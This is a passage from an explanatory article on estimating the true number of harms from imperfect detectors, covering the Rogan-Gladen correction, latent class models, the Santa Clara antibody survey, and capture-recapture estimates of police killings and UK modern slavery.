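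Where the bats were planted mattered just as much. People found 75% of those within 10 metres of a turbine, usually on open ground. A trial that used only those spots would have made human searchers look nearly as good as dogs. Trials can also give misleading results if the planted animals are larger or fresher than the ones that turbines kill, or if searchers realise they are being tested and look harder than usual.

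### Comparing two detectors without a reference standard

Sometimes there is no trusted reference standard. Hui and Walter (1980) showed in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* that two imperfect detectors can be enough to estimate error rates if researchers apply both to two populations with different true rates. Their method is a *latent class model*, which treats each case's true status as an unobserved class.

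In each population, researchers count the cases that both detectors flagged, that only the first flagged, that only the second flagged, and that neither flagged. These four shares add up to 1, so three of them carry independent information, and two populations supply six. There are also six unknowns, namely the sensitivity and specificity of each detector and the true rate in each population. For detectors A and B, the model predicts that

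share flagged by both = true rate × sensitivity of A × sensitivity of B + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity of A) × (1 − specificity of B)

The other shares have similar formulas, and a computer finds the six values that best match the data. A single population would give only three shares for five unknowns, so many different sets of values would fit equally well.

Multiplying the two sensitivities is correct only if the detectors' errors are independent once we know whether a case is harmful. Among harmful cases, a miss by A must not change the chance that B also misses. Among harmless cases, a false flag by A must not change the chance that B also raises one. The model also assumes that each detector has the same error rates in both populations.

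Independence often fails because some harms are harder to detect than others by any method. Suppose that half of 100 harms are obvious and half are subtle, and that A and B each flag 55% of the obvious ones and 5% of the subtle ones. Each then has an overall sensitivity of 30%. If their errors were independent, they would both flag about 9 harms, but here they both flag about 15. With all false flags removed, the model estimates A's sensitivity as the share of the 30 harms B flagged that A also flagged, which is about 50% instead of the true 30%.

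Shared false flags can be even more damaging when the harm is rare. Two independent detectors, A and B, like the one in the running example, would both flag about 9 of the 100 harms and 1 of the 999,900 harmless cases. If B also flagged one in ten of A's false flags, both would flag about 100 harmless cases. The model would attribute most of these shared flags to harm.

Six unknowns can usually reproduce six shares whether or not the errors are independent, so a good fit doesn't show that they are. A third population adds three shares and only one unknown, which leaves some room to test the assumptions. Choosing detectors that work in different ways, such as a blood test and a survey of symptoms, also helps. The calculations take much less work than reviewing 143,000 cases, but the answer depends heavily on an assumption that is hard to check.

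### Why measured sensitivity is often too high

Even a trusted reference standard can miss harms, and it will overstate the detector's sensitivity if it misses a larger share of the harms the detector missed than of those the detector flagged. In the running example, suppose that reviewers examine all million cases and recognise the 30 flagged harms but only half of the other 70. They find 65 harms and estimate the sensitivity at 30/65, or 46%. If they had also missed half of the flagged harms, they would have found 15 flagged and 35 unflagged harms and estimated the correct 30%.

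Medical records are likely to have this problem. A nurse who doesn't notice a harm won't write it in the patient's notes or file an incident report, so both sources miss it. In the inspector general's 2008 sample, physicians also didn't read the records that showed no sign of trouble at the first stage. Both gaps suggest that the true capture rate was below 14%. One known source of error would make the measured rate too low. The HHS Office of Inspector General warns that hospitals may have failed to find or hand over some incident reports, since the request came two years after the events. In the follow-up, according to Fierce Healthcare, hospitals' own reviews of medical records had picked up 54% of the captured events, so the detector and the reference standard partly relied on the same method.

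Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) compared record review with two other detection methods in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*. Their trigger tool lists clues for reviewers to look for, such as an abnormal laboratory result or an order to stop a drug. The inspector general's nurses also used a version of it. In 795 patient records from three American hospitals, reviewers using the tool found 354 harmful events. An automated search of discharge codes found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reports yielded 4.

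At one of the hospitals, a physician-led team reviewed the same patients' complete records. Measured against that review, the trigger tool identified 94.9% of the patients who had suffered harm, the discharge codes 5.8% and the voluntary reports none. The 94.9% is probably too high, because the trigger tool and the physician-led review both depended on what staff had written down. Classen and colleagues acknowledge that all their methods probably undercount harm. The event counts for the three methods add up to exactly 393, the total number of events they found. Either they credited each event to a single method, or no two methods found the same event, in which case the trigger tool missed all 39 events found by the other two.

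Errors in the reference standard can also make the detector look worse. If the reviewers wrongly judged 1 in 10,000 harmless cases to be harmful, they would add about 100 imaginary misses to the running example and estimate the sensitivity at 15%, half its true value. A second reviewer can prevent this with little effort by rechecking each supposed miss, because there are so few.

Planted cases tend to exaggerate sensitivity because people plant the kinds of harm they already know about. If half of all harms are obvious and half are subtle, as in the example with two detectors, a researcher who plants only obvious ones will measure a sensitivity of 55% instead of 30%. The multiplier then falls from 3.3 to 1.8, so a verified count of 30 gives an estimate of 55 harms when there were 100. Researchers can reduce this error by basing some planted cases on missed harms that were found in other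 ways, and by reporting sensitivity separately for each type.

Planted cases can also be harder to find than real ones. During a six-day search at five turbines in Pennsylvania, Arnett's dogs found 45 bats that had died there, and people found 19 of the same bats, or 42%. People had found only 14% of the bats planted at the same wind farm. The 42% is somewhat too high because the dogs missed some bats too. But the dogs had found 81% of the planted bats, and if they did as well with the real ones, people's true rate would still be at least 34%. People probably did better with the real bats because more of them lay on open ground.

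## Correcting a count with known error rates

Once researchers have estimated a detector's error rates, they can correct a count with a line or two of arithmetic. The result is fairly reliable if reviewers have already removed the false flags, but much less so otherwise.

### Dividing a verified count by the sensitivity

Dividing the 30 verified harms in the running example by the sensitivity of 0.30 gives 100.

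That answer is only as accurate as the sensitivity estimate of 0.30. Suppose that estimate came from 20 known harms, of which the detector flagged 6. The exact 95% interval for the sensitivity then runs from about 12% to 54%, and dividing 30 by each end gives corrected counts of roughly 250 and 55.

The count also varies by chance, but this matters less than the uncertainty in the sensitivity. The *standard error*, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is 34% of the total from the sensitivity alone and 39% when the variation in the count is included. Running the detector on ten times as many cases would reduce it only to about 35%, while measuring the sensitivity on 80 known harms instead of 20 would reduce it to 25%.

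Using a separate sensitivity for each kind of harm can make the estimated total unstable. If the detector catches only 5% of subtle harms, finding one more of them raises the estimate by 20.

### Subtracting false flags that nobody has checked

For a raw count, researchers have to remove the false flags by arithmetic. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate in the identity for the apparent rate gives

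apparent rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The Rogan-Gladen estimator, from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978), corrects the apparent rate, which is the share of cases flagged. It subtracts the rate of false flags the detector would produce if no case were harmful, then divides the result by the difference between the detector's chances of flagging a harmful case and a harmless one. If that difference is zero, the flags carry no information about the true rate and the formula would divide by zero.

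In the running example, the apparent rate is 1,030 in a million, or 0.00103. With a specificity of 0.999 the numerator is 0.00003 and the denominator 0.299, which gives a true rate of 0.0001, or 100 harms. The correction works perfectly, but only because the specificity is exactly right:

| Assumed specificity | False flags if no case were harmful | Flags left over | Estimated harms |
|---|---|---|---|
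| 0.9991 | 900 | 130 | about 430 |
| 0.9990 | 1,000 | 30 | 100 |
| 0.9989 | 1,100 | −70 | about −230 |

The false-flag rates in neighbouring rows differ by one in 10,000 harmless cases. Reviewers would have to run the detector on about 400,000 cases known to be harmless to tell these rates apart with reasonable confidence.

A negative answer means the detector raised fewer flags than the assumed specificity predicts if none of the cases were harmful. That can happen by chance, or because the specificity was estimated from cases unlike the ones being counted. Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, mention an Australian survey of the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* that reported only uncorrected rates. Corrected rates for two of its age groups would have been negative.

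Researchers usually replace a negative estimate with zero, which readers can mistake for a finding that the harm does not occur. An online calculator from Ausvet prints "<0" instead, so users can see that the inputs conflict. Flor and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to correct the count until the detector's error rates are clearer.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that an observed rate rules out some combinations of sensitivity and specificity. Ignoring chance variation, 1,030 flags in a million cases require a specificity of at least 0.99897. If the specificity were 1, all the flags would be real and there would be about 3,400 harms in total. Someone who knows the sensitivity but nothing about the specificity can therefore say only that the number of harms is between zero and about 3,400.

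### Where the uncertainty comes from

Rogan and Gladen also derived a variance for the case where both error rates are estimates. As Edwards and colleagues give it, the variance is the sum of three terms divided by (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²:

count term = apparent rate × (1 − apparent rate) ÷ number of cases

sensitivity term = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) × true rate² ÷ number of known harms tested

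specificity term = specificity × (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)² ÷ number of known harmless cases tested

When a harm is rare, squaring the true rate makes the sensitivity term tiny, while (1 − true rate)² is almost 1 and leaves the specificity term at full size. Suppose researchers in the running example validate the detector on 20 known harms and 10,000 known harmless cases. The standard errors, which are the square roots of the variances, come out as follows:

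| Source of uncertainty | Standard error, in harms per million cases |
|---|---|
| Count of flags | 107 |
| Sensitivity | 34 |
| Specificity | 1,057 |
| All three together | 1,063 |

The value in the first row is already larger than the 100 harms to be estimated. The number of false flags varies by about 32 from one batch to the next, and dividing by 0.299 more than triples that variation. This raw count would not be useful even if we knew both error rates exactly.

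The same problem can arise with more common conditions if the validation sample is small. Edwards and colleagues correct the results of a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given 1 false positive among 32 uninfected women. The corrected rate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

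About 80% of that variance comes from the 32 uninfected women. The corrected rate would have been 5.7% if none of them had tested positive, and negative if two had.

The variance formula also fails when a validation study finds no errors at all. A test with no false positives among 48 uninfected people, like the one in Andorra, would have a specificity term of zero, as if its specificity were certain. Lang and Reiczigel proposed an interval in 2014 that deals with this by adding a few imaginary cases. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, write out the steps, which for a 95% interval are:

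1. Add one flagged and one unflagged case to the known harms, and the same to the known harmless cases. Add 1.92 of each to the main count.
2. Calculate the corrected rate and its standard error from these adjusted figures.
3. Shift the centre of the interval by 2 × 1.96² × [true rate × variance of the sensitivity − (1 − true rate) × variance of the specificity]. Each variance here is the error rate times 1 minus itself, divided by the adjusted number of validation cases.
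4. Go 1.96 standard errors in each direction, and cut off anything below 0 or above 1.

For the HIV survey, this gives an interval from 0 to about 8.6%. For the running example, where 10 of the 10,000 known harmless cases and 6 of the 20 known harms were flagged, it gives an interval from 0 to about 1,800 harms.

Flor and colleagues compared several kinds of interval on about a million simulated surveys. The older intervals, most of which treat the error rates as exactly known, contained the true rate far less often than the intended 95% of the time. The Lang-Reiczigel interval and a Bayesian one both came close to 95%. But the simulated true rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so the comparison is weak evidence about how the intervals perform for harms that affect 1 case in 10,000.

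### The Santa Clara antibody survey

An early coronavirus survey shows how much a few false positives can change an estimate. In April 2020, Bendavid and colleagues at Stanford tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies, and 50 of them (1.5%) tested positive. After weighting the sample to match the county's population, they estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected, which was 50 to 85 times the number of recorded cases. This implied that the virus killed 0.12% to 0.2% of those it infected, compared with earlier estimates of 0.5% to 1% from places with outbreaks.

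In validation studies, the test had been positive for 2 of 401 samples known to lack antibodies and for 103 of 122 known to have them. The best estimate of its false positive rate is 0.5%, which would account for about 17 of the 50 positives. But the exact 95% confidence interval for that rate extends to 1.8%, and a rate of 1.5% would be enough to account for all 50.

Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed the survey with a method that includes this uncertainty in the result. A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing the data. They gave the infection rate, the sensitivity and the specificity each a prior that makes all values between 0 and 1 equally likely.

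The analysis then weights every combination of the three values by how well it predicts the survey and both validation results. A specificity of 98%, for instance, would produce about 8 false positives in the 401 samples, but there were only 2, so combinations that include that specificity get little weight. The weighted combinations give a distribution for the infection rate, which cannot be negative because the prior ruled that out. The shortest interval containing 95% of this distribution runs from 0 to 1.8%.

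Bendavid and colleagues later expanded their validation data to 13 studies of specificity and 3 of sensitivity. They pooled these as if the test performed identically in each, but the results varied too much between studies for that to be plausible. Gelman and Carpenter therefore used a *hierarchical model*, in which each study has its own error rates, drawn from a common distribution. The model also estimates the spread of that distribution.

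Only three studies measured sensitivity, so the data say little about how much it varies between studies. Under a weak prior, the model allowed a sensitivity as low as 6.5%, and the upper end of the interval for the infection rate was 16%. (If a test finds only one infection in ten, 1.5% positive could mean that 15% were infected.) The analysis then used a stronger prior, under which the sensitivity in a new study would typically fall between about 78% and 87%, and similarly limited how much specificity could vary.

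| Analysis | Interval for the infection rate |
|---|---|
| Original, weighted to match the county | 2.5% to 4.2% |
| Revised by the same team, unweighted | 0.7% to 1.8% |
| Bayesian, one set of error rates | 0% to 1.8% |
| Bayesian, error rates vary, weak prior | 0% to 16% |
| Bayesian, error rates vary, stronger prior | 0.1% to 2.1% |

The revised figures come from *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*, which also reports the team's weighted estimate of 1.3% to 4.7%. The Bayesian intervals are unweighted because the raw data were not available, so they are best compared with the second row. In an earlier blog post, *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020), Gelman estimated 0.3% to 2.4%.

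Gelman and Carpenter concluded that the data were consistent with the original estimate but also with almost no infections, so the survey could not support a claim about how deadly the virus was. A non-Bayesian analysis by Fithian also found that, once it allowed specificity to vary between studies, the survey could not rule out an infection rate of zero.

The choice of prior matters, since it moved the upper limit from 16% to 2.1%. But pooling the studies also amounts to an extreme prior, because it assumes that the error rates do not vary at all. With the stronger prior, the amount of variation allowed is at least explicit, and readers who find it unreasonable can change it.

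### When no validation data exist

The Santa Clara researchers had small validation samples, but many official statistics have none, so the sensitivity has to come from the prior. In *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, Stoner and colleagues (2019) estimated how many tuberculosis cases Brazil's surveillance system missed in each of 557 small regions from 2012 to 2014.

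The model multiplies the expected number of true cases in each region by the probability that the system records a case. The recorded counts depend only on this product, so 100 recorded cases fit 125 true cases with 80% recorded just as well as 200 with 50% recorded, and no amount of this kind of data can distinguish the two.

Stoner and colleagues took the missing information from the World Health Organization, which had estimated that Brazil detected 91%, 84% and 87% of cases in the three years. They turned these estimates into a prior for the recording probability in a region of average performance, centred on about 88% with 95% of its weight between roughly 70% and 96%. Under that prior, before the model has used any of the counts, 100 recorded cases in such a region correspond to between 104 and 144 true cases.

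The model estimated that tens of thousands of cases may have gone unrecorded each year. That total depends heavily on the accuracy of the WHO figures.

The data are more informative about differences between regions. The researchers used the share of patients who started treatment within a day as a proxy for how well each local programme worked. Where fewer than 10% did so, the estimated probability of recording a case was about two-thirds of what it was where more than 90% did. Even this pattern assumes that prompt treatment is related to how many cases the system records and not to how many occur, because the model cannot separate the two by itself.

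In simulations, the model's intervals were reliable unless the prior was narrow and centred far from the truth. The researchers first derived a narrower prior from the WHO figures, but widened it when the simulations suggested that even a modest error in its centre would make the intervals too narrow. They also found that complete counts for some regions reduced the uncertainty more than a narrower prior did. A health authority that wants a better national total could therefore start by searching exhaustively for cases in a few regions.

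### Whether correcting makes the estimate worse

A correction removes bias but adds noise, and the noise can be the larger problem. *A decision criterion for the application of the Rogan-Gladen estimator* (Greiner, 2003) addresses when researchers should apply the formula.

In the running example, the raw count of 1,030 is too high by 930. Suppose researchers correct it with a specificity measured on 5,000 harmless cases, where they can expect about 5 false flags. One false flag more or less changes the corrected count by nearly 670 harms. Even if the researchers replace negative counts with zero, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 1,000 harms, slightly larger than the raw count's error. With 10,000 harmless cases, the typical error falls to about 720, and the corrected count becomes more accurate than the raw one.

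Lee and colleagues show that correction reduces bias even with quite small validation samples. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, a handful of cases appears to be enough under their formula. But the result concerns only bias, and individual estimates can still be far from the true rate even if they are right on average.

The uncorrected figure's interval is much too narrow. Accounting only for chance variation gives the 1,030 flags a 95% interval from about 970 to 1,090, but the true number is 100. Collecting more data would only tighten the interval around the wrong value. The corrected interval of 0 to 1,800 is far wider, but it contains the true number. Haile (2023), in *Potential for bias in (sero)prevalence estimates*, notes that correction methods are not routinely used in public health.

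The objection holds for single-number estimates. With a small validation sample, neither 1,030 nor the formula's result is a good estimate, and having the smaller typical error does not make either one informative. But the objection does not justify publishing the raw count with its narrow interval.

### When to correct, give a range or check the flags

If the flags are few and a better method exists for judging individual cases, reviewers should check the flags before anyone corrects the count. Checking 1,030 flags at two minutes each takes about 34 hours. Dividing the 30 confirmed harms by a sensitivity measured on 20 known harms gives an estimate of 100 with a standard error of 39. Correcting the unchecked count gives a standard error of 1,063, and researchers would need more than 7 million known harmless cases to reduce specificity's contribution to that error to 39 harms. Santa Clara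 had only 50 positives to check, and Gelman and Carpenter suggest retesting positive results as one way to make progress. A different kind of test would be best, because the same one might repeat its mistakes.

When checking is impossible, researchers can correct a raw count if the top of the 95% interval for the false flag rate is well below the apparent rate. Because 16.5% of the Polish tapeworm samples tested positive, an error of 0.0001 in the specificity would make no noticeable difference. The detector must also have the same sensitivity and specificity on the validation cases as on the cases being counted, though the share of harms can differ. Lee and colleagues find that some other corrections, including prediction-powered inference, can become biased when the two sets of cases differ.

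If the interval for the false flag rate reaches the apparent rate, as it did in Santa Clara and in the HIV survey, researchers should give a range rather than a single best number. They should also give a range when the sensitivity comes from a prior, as in Brazil, and show how the total changes under other plausible priors. In either case, they should publish the raw count and the numbers of validation cases so that others can redo the correction when better estimates of the error rates appear.

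## Estimating the total from overlapping lists

All the corrections so far need a figure for the detector's sensitivity, from a validation study or from a prior. If two detectors each produce a list of identifiable cases of the same harm, researchers can get that figure from the overlap between the lists. Ecologists developed this method to count animals and call it *capture-recapture*. With three or more lists, it is often called *multiple systems estimation*.

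### Two lists

Suppose the police have a list of 60 victims of some crime, a charity has a list of 50, and 20 people are on both. The police know about 20 of the charity's 50 victims, or 40%. If they know about the same share of all victims, their 60 must be 40% of the total, which is therefore 150. In general,

estimated total = cases on list A × cases on list B ÷ cases on both lists

The two lists name 90 different people (60 + 50 − 20), so 60 of the estimated 150 victims are on neither. Using the charity's list as a validation sample gives the police list a sensitivity of 0.40 (20/50) and a multiplier of 2.5.

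Statisticians call this the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, but the idea is much older. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) traces it to John Graunt's estimate of London's population in 1661. Quetelet, who worried about the dark figure of crime, recommended it for censuses but gave it up when a critic questioned its assumptions.

When the overlap is small, the formula tends to give too high an answer, and with no overlap it divides by zero. Chapman's version from 1951 avoids both problems by adding 1 to each number and subtracting 1 at the end:

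(60 + 1) × (50 + 1) ÷ (20 + 1) − 1 = 147

The usual standard error for this estimate is about 20, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 109 to 186. The estimate is much less stable when fewer people appear on both lists. If the lists shared only 2 people, the simple formula would give 1,500, and finding one more match would reduce that to 1,000.

### What has to be true

The matching has to be correct. If misspelt names hide 5 of the 20 shared victims, the estimate rises from 150 to 200. The entries also have to be real cases. If 10 people on each list were not victims, and none of them were on both lists, the genuine entries would give an estimate of 100.

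The population has to be closed, meaning nobody joins or leaves it between the two lists. A victim who escaped abroad in March can't appear on a list that the charity started in April. This turnover shrinks the overlap, so the estimate is higher than the number of victims at any one time.

Every case should have the same chance of appearing on a given list. Otherwise, cases that are easy to find tend to appear on both lists and difficult ones on neither. In an earlier example, two detectors each flagged 55% of obvious harms and 5% of subtle ones. Each caught 30 harms, and about 15 of these were caught by both. The formula would estimate a total of 60 harms, but there were 100.

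Finally, the lists have to be independent, meaning that being on one does not change a person's chance of being on the other. Suppose there are 150 victims, but the charity refers some of its clients to the police, which raises the overlap from 20 to 30. The estimate falls to 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100. The two lists together name 80 people, so the estimate implies that 20 victims are missing from both lists, when the true number is 70. Dependence in the other direction, as when a charity's clients avoid the police, makes the estimate too high.

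Nothing in the two lists can reveal this error. They supply three counts (police only, charity only, both), and the formula uses up all three to estimate the total and the two sensitivities. A hundred victims on independent lists would produce the same data as 150 victims on dependent ones. Researchers can, however, calculate how much a given amount of dependence would matter:

cases on neither list = odds ratio × (A only × B only) ÷ both

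The odds ratio is the odds of being on list B for people on list A, divided by the same odds for people not on list A. It equals 1 when the lists are independent. Here 30 victims are on the police list only and 20 are on the charity's list only, so an odds ratio of 1 gives 20 victims on neither list, and an odds ratio of 3.5 gives the correct 70. Anyone who publishes a two-list estimate could show the totals for a few plausible odds ratios.

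### What a third list adds

Suppose a hospital has also identified 60 of the 150 victims, independently of the police and the charity:

| | On the hospital's list | Not on it |
|---|---|---|
| Police and charity | 12 | 18 |
| Police only | 12 | 18 |
| Charity only | 8 | 12 |
| Neither | 28 | unknown |

The hospital's list includes 28 victims whom both the police and the charity missed, so we can calculate the odds ratio between the police and charity lists among people on the hospital's list. It is 12 × 28 ÷ (12 × 8) = 3.5. If the same ratio holds for everybody else, the number of victims on none of the lists is 3.5 × 18 × 12 ÷ 18 = 42. Adding the 108 people on at least one list gives the correct total of 150.

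*Log-linear models* extend this reasoning to any number of lists. They express the expected count for each combination of lists as a product, which becomes a sum when one takes logarithms. For people on lists A and B and no others,

expected count = base × factor for A × factor for B × factor for the pair A and B

The base is the expected number of people on no list, which researchers want to estimate. A pair factor above 1 means the two lists share more people than they would by chance, and a factor below 1 means they share fewer.

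Three lists give seven counts, but the full model has eight terms: the base, three list factors, three pair factors and one factor for all three lists together. Researchers fix the last factor at 1, which means assuming that the odds ratio of 3.5 also holds outside the hospital's list. Binette and Steorts stress that no data can test this assumption. If the ratio were 7 among people the hospital had not seen, 84 victims would be missing instead of 42. A third list therefore lets researchers allow for dependence between pairs of lists, but it requires an assumption that is weaker but harder to judge. With more lists, there are more possible terms, and researchers have to decide which to include.

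The statistician Anne Chao published a lower bound in 1987 that avoids this choice. It allows for cases that differ in how easy they are to find, and it needs only the number of cases on exactly one list and on exactly two:

unlisted cases ≥ [(lists − 1) ÷ lists] × (cases on exactly one list)² ÷ (2 × cases on exactly two lists)

If all cases were equally easy to find and all lists equally thorough, this bound would equal the number of unlisted cases, apart from chance error. When some cases are harder to find than others, the harder ones are more likely to be unlisted, and the true number is higher than the bound. In the example, 58 people are on one list and 38 on two, so the bound is about 30 unlisted victims, or 138 in total, while the true total is 150. The bound isn't a guaranteed minimum, because it can be too high if the lists differ greatly in size or overlap less than they would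 by chance.

### Deaths caused by police in the United States

For some years the US government kept two counts of people killed by police. The Arrest-Related Deaths programme relied on a coordinator in each state, and the FBI collected homicide reports from police agencies. *Arrest-Related Deaths Program Assessment* (Banks, Couzens and colleagues, 2015), a report for the Bureau of Justice Statistics, compared the two counts for 2003 to 2009 and 2011. In those years, 1,681 deaths appeared on both lists, 1,939 only in the arrest-related programme and 1,704 only in the FBI's reports.

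The two-list formula gives a total of about 7,290. To allow for unequal chances of being listed, the researchers applied it separately to groups defined by age and race and added the results, which raised the total to 7,427. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Assessment of Coverage in the Arrest-Related Deaths Program* (2015) estimated that the programme's list covered 49% of deaths and the FBI's covered 46%, while 28% were on neither list.

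The researchers had no names to match, so they looked for records from the same police agency, year and sex, then compared age, date and race. Where several matches were plausible, they picked one at random. Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimated coverage varied by less than 2 percentage points. This suggests that the random choices had little effect, but repetition can't reveal errors in the agency codes, which would hide a match every time.

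Some agencies had reported to neither system. Banks and colleagues calculated the 49% as if these agencies had killed nobody, so they treated it as an upper limit. For a lower limit, they used the overlap to estimate how many agencies were missing and assumed that those had as many killings as the agencies on record. This reduced their estimate of the programme's coverage to 36%, which would mean about 9,900 deaths. The lower estimate of coverage is probably too low, since agencies in both systems averaged 5.2 killings and those in only one averaged 1.5. The true coverage could also be above 49% if deaths missing from one system were more likely to be in the other. In 2011, for example, twelve states reported deaths to the arrest-related programme and none to the FBI.

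A later study in the *Lancet*, *Fatal police violence by race and state in the USA, 1980–2019* (2021), compared the national statistics compiled from death certificates with three databases that journalists and campaigners had built from news reports and public records: Fatal Encounters, Mapping Police Violence and The Counted. The researchers used The Counted, which the *Guardian* newspaper ran in 2015 and 2016, as their reference standard and assumed that it was complete, so this was not a capture-recapture study even though it used several lists.

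They then used regression to estimate the ratio between the death rates in each pair of databases, by state and by race. Comparisons with The Counted cover only two years, but the other databases overlap with one another and with the official statistics in other years, which gave the researchers 5.5 times as much data. They divided the official counts by the estimated reporting rates, corrected the other databases in a similar way, and fitted a smooth 1980–2019 series to the results.

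Police killed an estimated 30,800 people in the United States from 1980 to 2018, and official statistics assigned 55.5% of these deaths to other causes. Death certificates have a space for describing how the injury occurred, and if the doctor or coroner does not mention the police there, the death usually counts as an ordinary homicide. Official statistics missed 84% of the deaths in Oklahoma and 16% in Maryland, so the official counts must be multiplied by about 6 and 1.2, respectively, to reach the estimated totals.

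The 95% interval for the national figure, 54.8% to 56.2%, is too narrow. The researchers used no independent database for the years before 2005, so their correction for that period relies on a relationship observed later. Fatal Encounters has figures for 2000 to 2004, but the researchers left them out because they doubted that they were complete. The Counted was also incomplete. The *Lancet* study cites earlier research that linked individual records for 2015 and estimated 1,166 deaths, of which The Counted had 1,086 and the official statistics 524. If that is right, the *Lancet* estimate of 1,110 for the same year is about 5% too low. This error is small compared with the official undercount, and it does not change the finding that death certificates miss more than half of these deaths.

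### Modern slavery in the United Kingdom

The British estimates are much less secure, because the lists barely overlap. In 2013 the National Crime Agency knew of 2,744 potential victims of human trafficking. Silverman (2014), in *Modern Slavery*, sorted them into five lists by who had reported them: local authorities, charities and other non-government organisations, the police (including the agency itself), other government bodies, and the public. Only 221 people were on more than one list, and 13 of the 31 possible combinations of lists contained no one.

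Silverman, then chief scientific adviser to the Home Office, began with a log-linear model in which all lists were independent. He added one pair factor at a time, choosing whichever most improved a score called AIC, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra terms. The final model had six of the ten possible pair factors and gave an estimate of 11,313, with a 95% interval that he rounded to 10,000 to 13,000. He called the findings tentative, but they became part of the government's strategy leading to the Modern Slavery Act 2015.

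Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, objected that Silverman had used the data to choose the model and then calculated the interval as if he had known the right model in advance. When they included all ten pair factors, the estimate hardly changed, at 11,233, but the interval widened to between 6,155 and 20,761. They also simulated 10,000 datasets from a model with a known answer. The "95%" intervals from Silverman's procedure contained the true number 39% of the time, compared with 94% when they included every pair.

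Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Silverman's model left out the factors for groups of three lists and so assumed, without evidence, that they were 1. Whitehead and colleagues started from a model with all the pair and three-list factors and removed those that did not improve the AIC. This gave an estimate of 5,552 victims, with an interval from 4,407 to 7,485 that lies entirely below the original one. They concluded that researchers should perhaps stop estimating the total and track the recorded number instead.

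By then Silverman (2019) had published his own tests of how much the choice of model matters, in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*. He fitted all 1,024 combinations of pair factors. Most gave totals near his original one, but a separate group gave much larger totals. That group included the best model by BIC, a score that penalises extra terms more heavily. Two existing Bayesian methods gave middle estimates of 22,000 and 23,000. In Dutch data, merging the two smallest of six lists raised his original procedure's estimate from 60,300 to 146,000.

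When Silverman left out reports from the public, the larger British totals disappeared and both Bayesian methods gave about 12,000. Those reports often lacked the details needed to match them, and only 20 of the 336 people in them were on another list. Failed matching may therefore explain some of that list's apparently lower overlap than expected with the others. Silverman also proposed a new Bayesian method that shrinks the pair factors towards independence and drops the weakly supported ones. It gave about 11,000 to 14,000, close to his original range.

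Chan, Silverman and Vincent developed another method for lists with little or no overlap in *Multiple Systems Estimation for Sparse Capture Data* (2019). Its intervals allow for the uncertainty in choosing a model, which answers the first objection, but it leaves out three-list factors. Binette and Steorts found that it gave 10,000 to 15,000 victims at the significance threshold its developers had used for adding pair factors, and 10,000 to 30,000 at a very slightly stricter one. They recommend reporting results for a range of thresholds. Supporters and critics exchanged further replies in 2020. Binette and Steorts say these replies almost exactly repeated a dispute among epidemiologists two decades earlier.

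With 2,523 people on exactly one list and 214 on exactly two, Chao's bound is about 14,600 people in total, which is more than Silverman's estimate. But the lists range in size from 94 to 1,169 people, and some overlap less than chance would predict, so the bound may well be too high here.

The overlaps suggest that the authorities missed many victims, but they cannot support a range as narrow as 10,000 to 13,000. The range of about 6,000 to 21,000 is more defensible, but it holds only if the three-list factors are all 1.

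The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Modern Slavery Prevalence Estimation in the UK* (2025) lists five British estimates, from 8,300 to 136,000, which differ partly because they define slavery differently. It still recommends multiple systems estimation as the least biased method for slavery as a whole. (Its authors work at the University of Nottingham's Rights Lab, where Silverman also worked when he published his 2019 paper.) It also notes that when several organisations refer the same person, the Home Office merges the referrals into one record, which erases the overlap that the method needs.

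### Making one list independent by design

Researchers who can create their own list can make it independent of an existing one. In an *anchor-stream design*, they wait until the existing list has closed and then test a small random sample of the whole population. Because the sample is random, people on the first list are as likely to be in it as anyone else. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the design for settings such as a university campus during an epidemic.

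Suppose 2,000 of a university's 10,000 students come forward for testing, and the university lists the 60 who are infected. It then tests a random 1,000 of the 10,000 and finds 15 infections, 6 of them already on the list. Because the sample included one student in ten, the 9 new cases suggest about 90 unlisted infections, or about 150 in all.

The two-list formula also gives 150 (60 × 15 ÷ 6), with a standard error of about 45, but it estimates the sampling fraction from those 6 matches even though the university knows the fraction exactly. Using the random sample alone gives a standard error of 37, and combining the list with the known fraction reduces it to 28. The university should wait until voluntary testing ends to tell students they are in the sample, since knowing earlier might affect whether they come forward.

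Ge and colleagues extend the design to imperfect tests by applying the Rogan-Gladen correction separately to three groups of students: those tested only voluntarily, those tested only in the sample, and those tested both ways. They take the test's sensitivity and specificity from its manufacturer, which is risky when infections are uncommon. If 1% of uninfected people test positive, the 800 sampled students who had not volunteered for testing would produce about 8 false positives alongside the 9 real infections.

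The design requires a register of the population to sample from, and nobody has one for victims of slavery. It also works best for fairly common harms, because a small random sample may contain no cases of a rare one. For rare harms, researchers have to look for a group whose cases are discovered for an unrelated reason, such as the organ donors used in the American rabies estimate.

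## Estimating the total from special groups, death records and surveys

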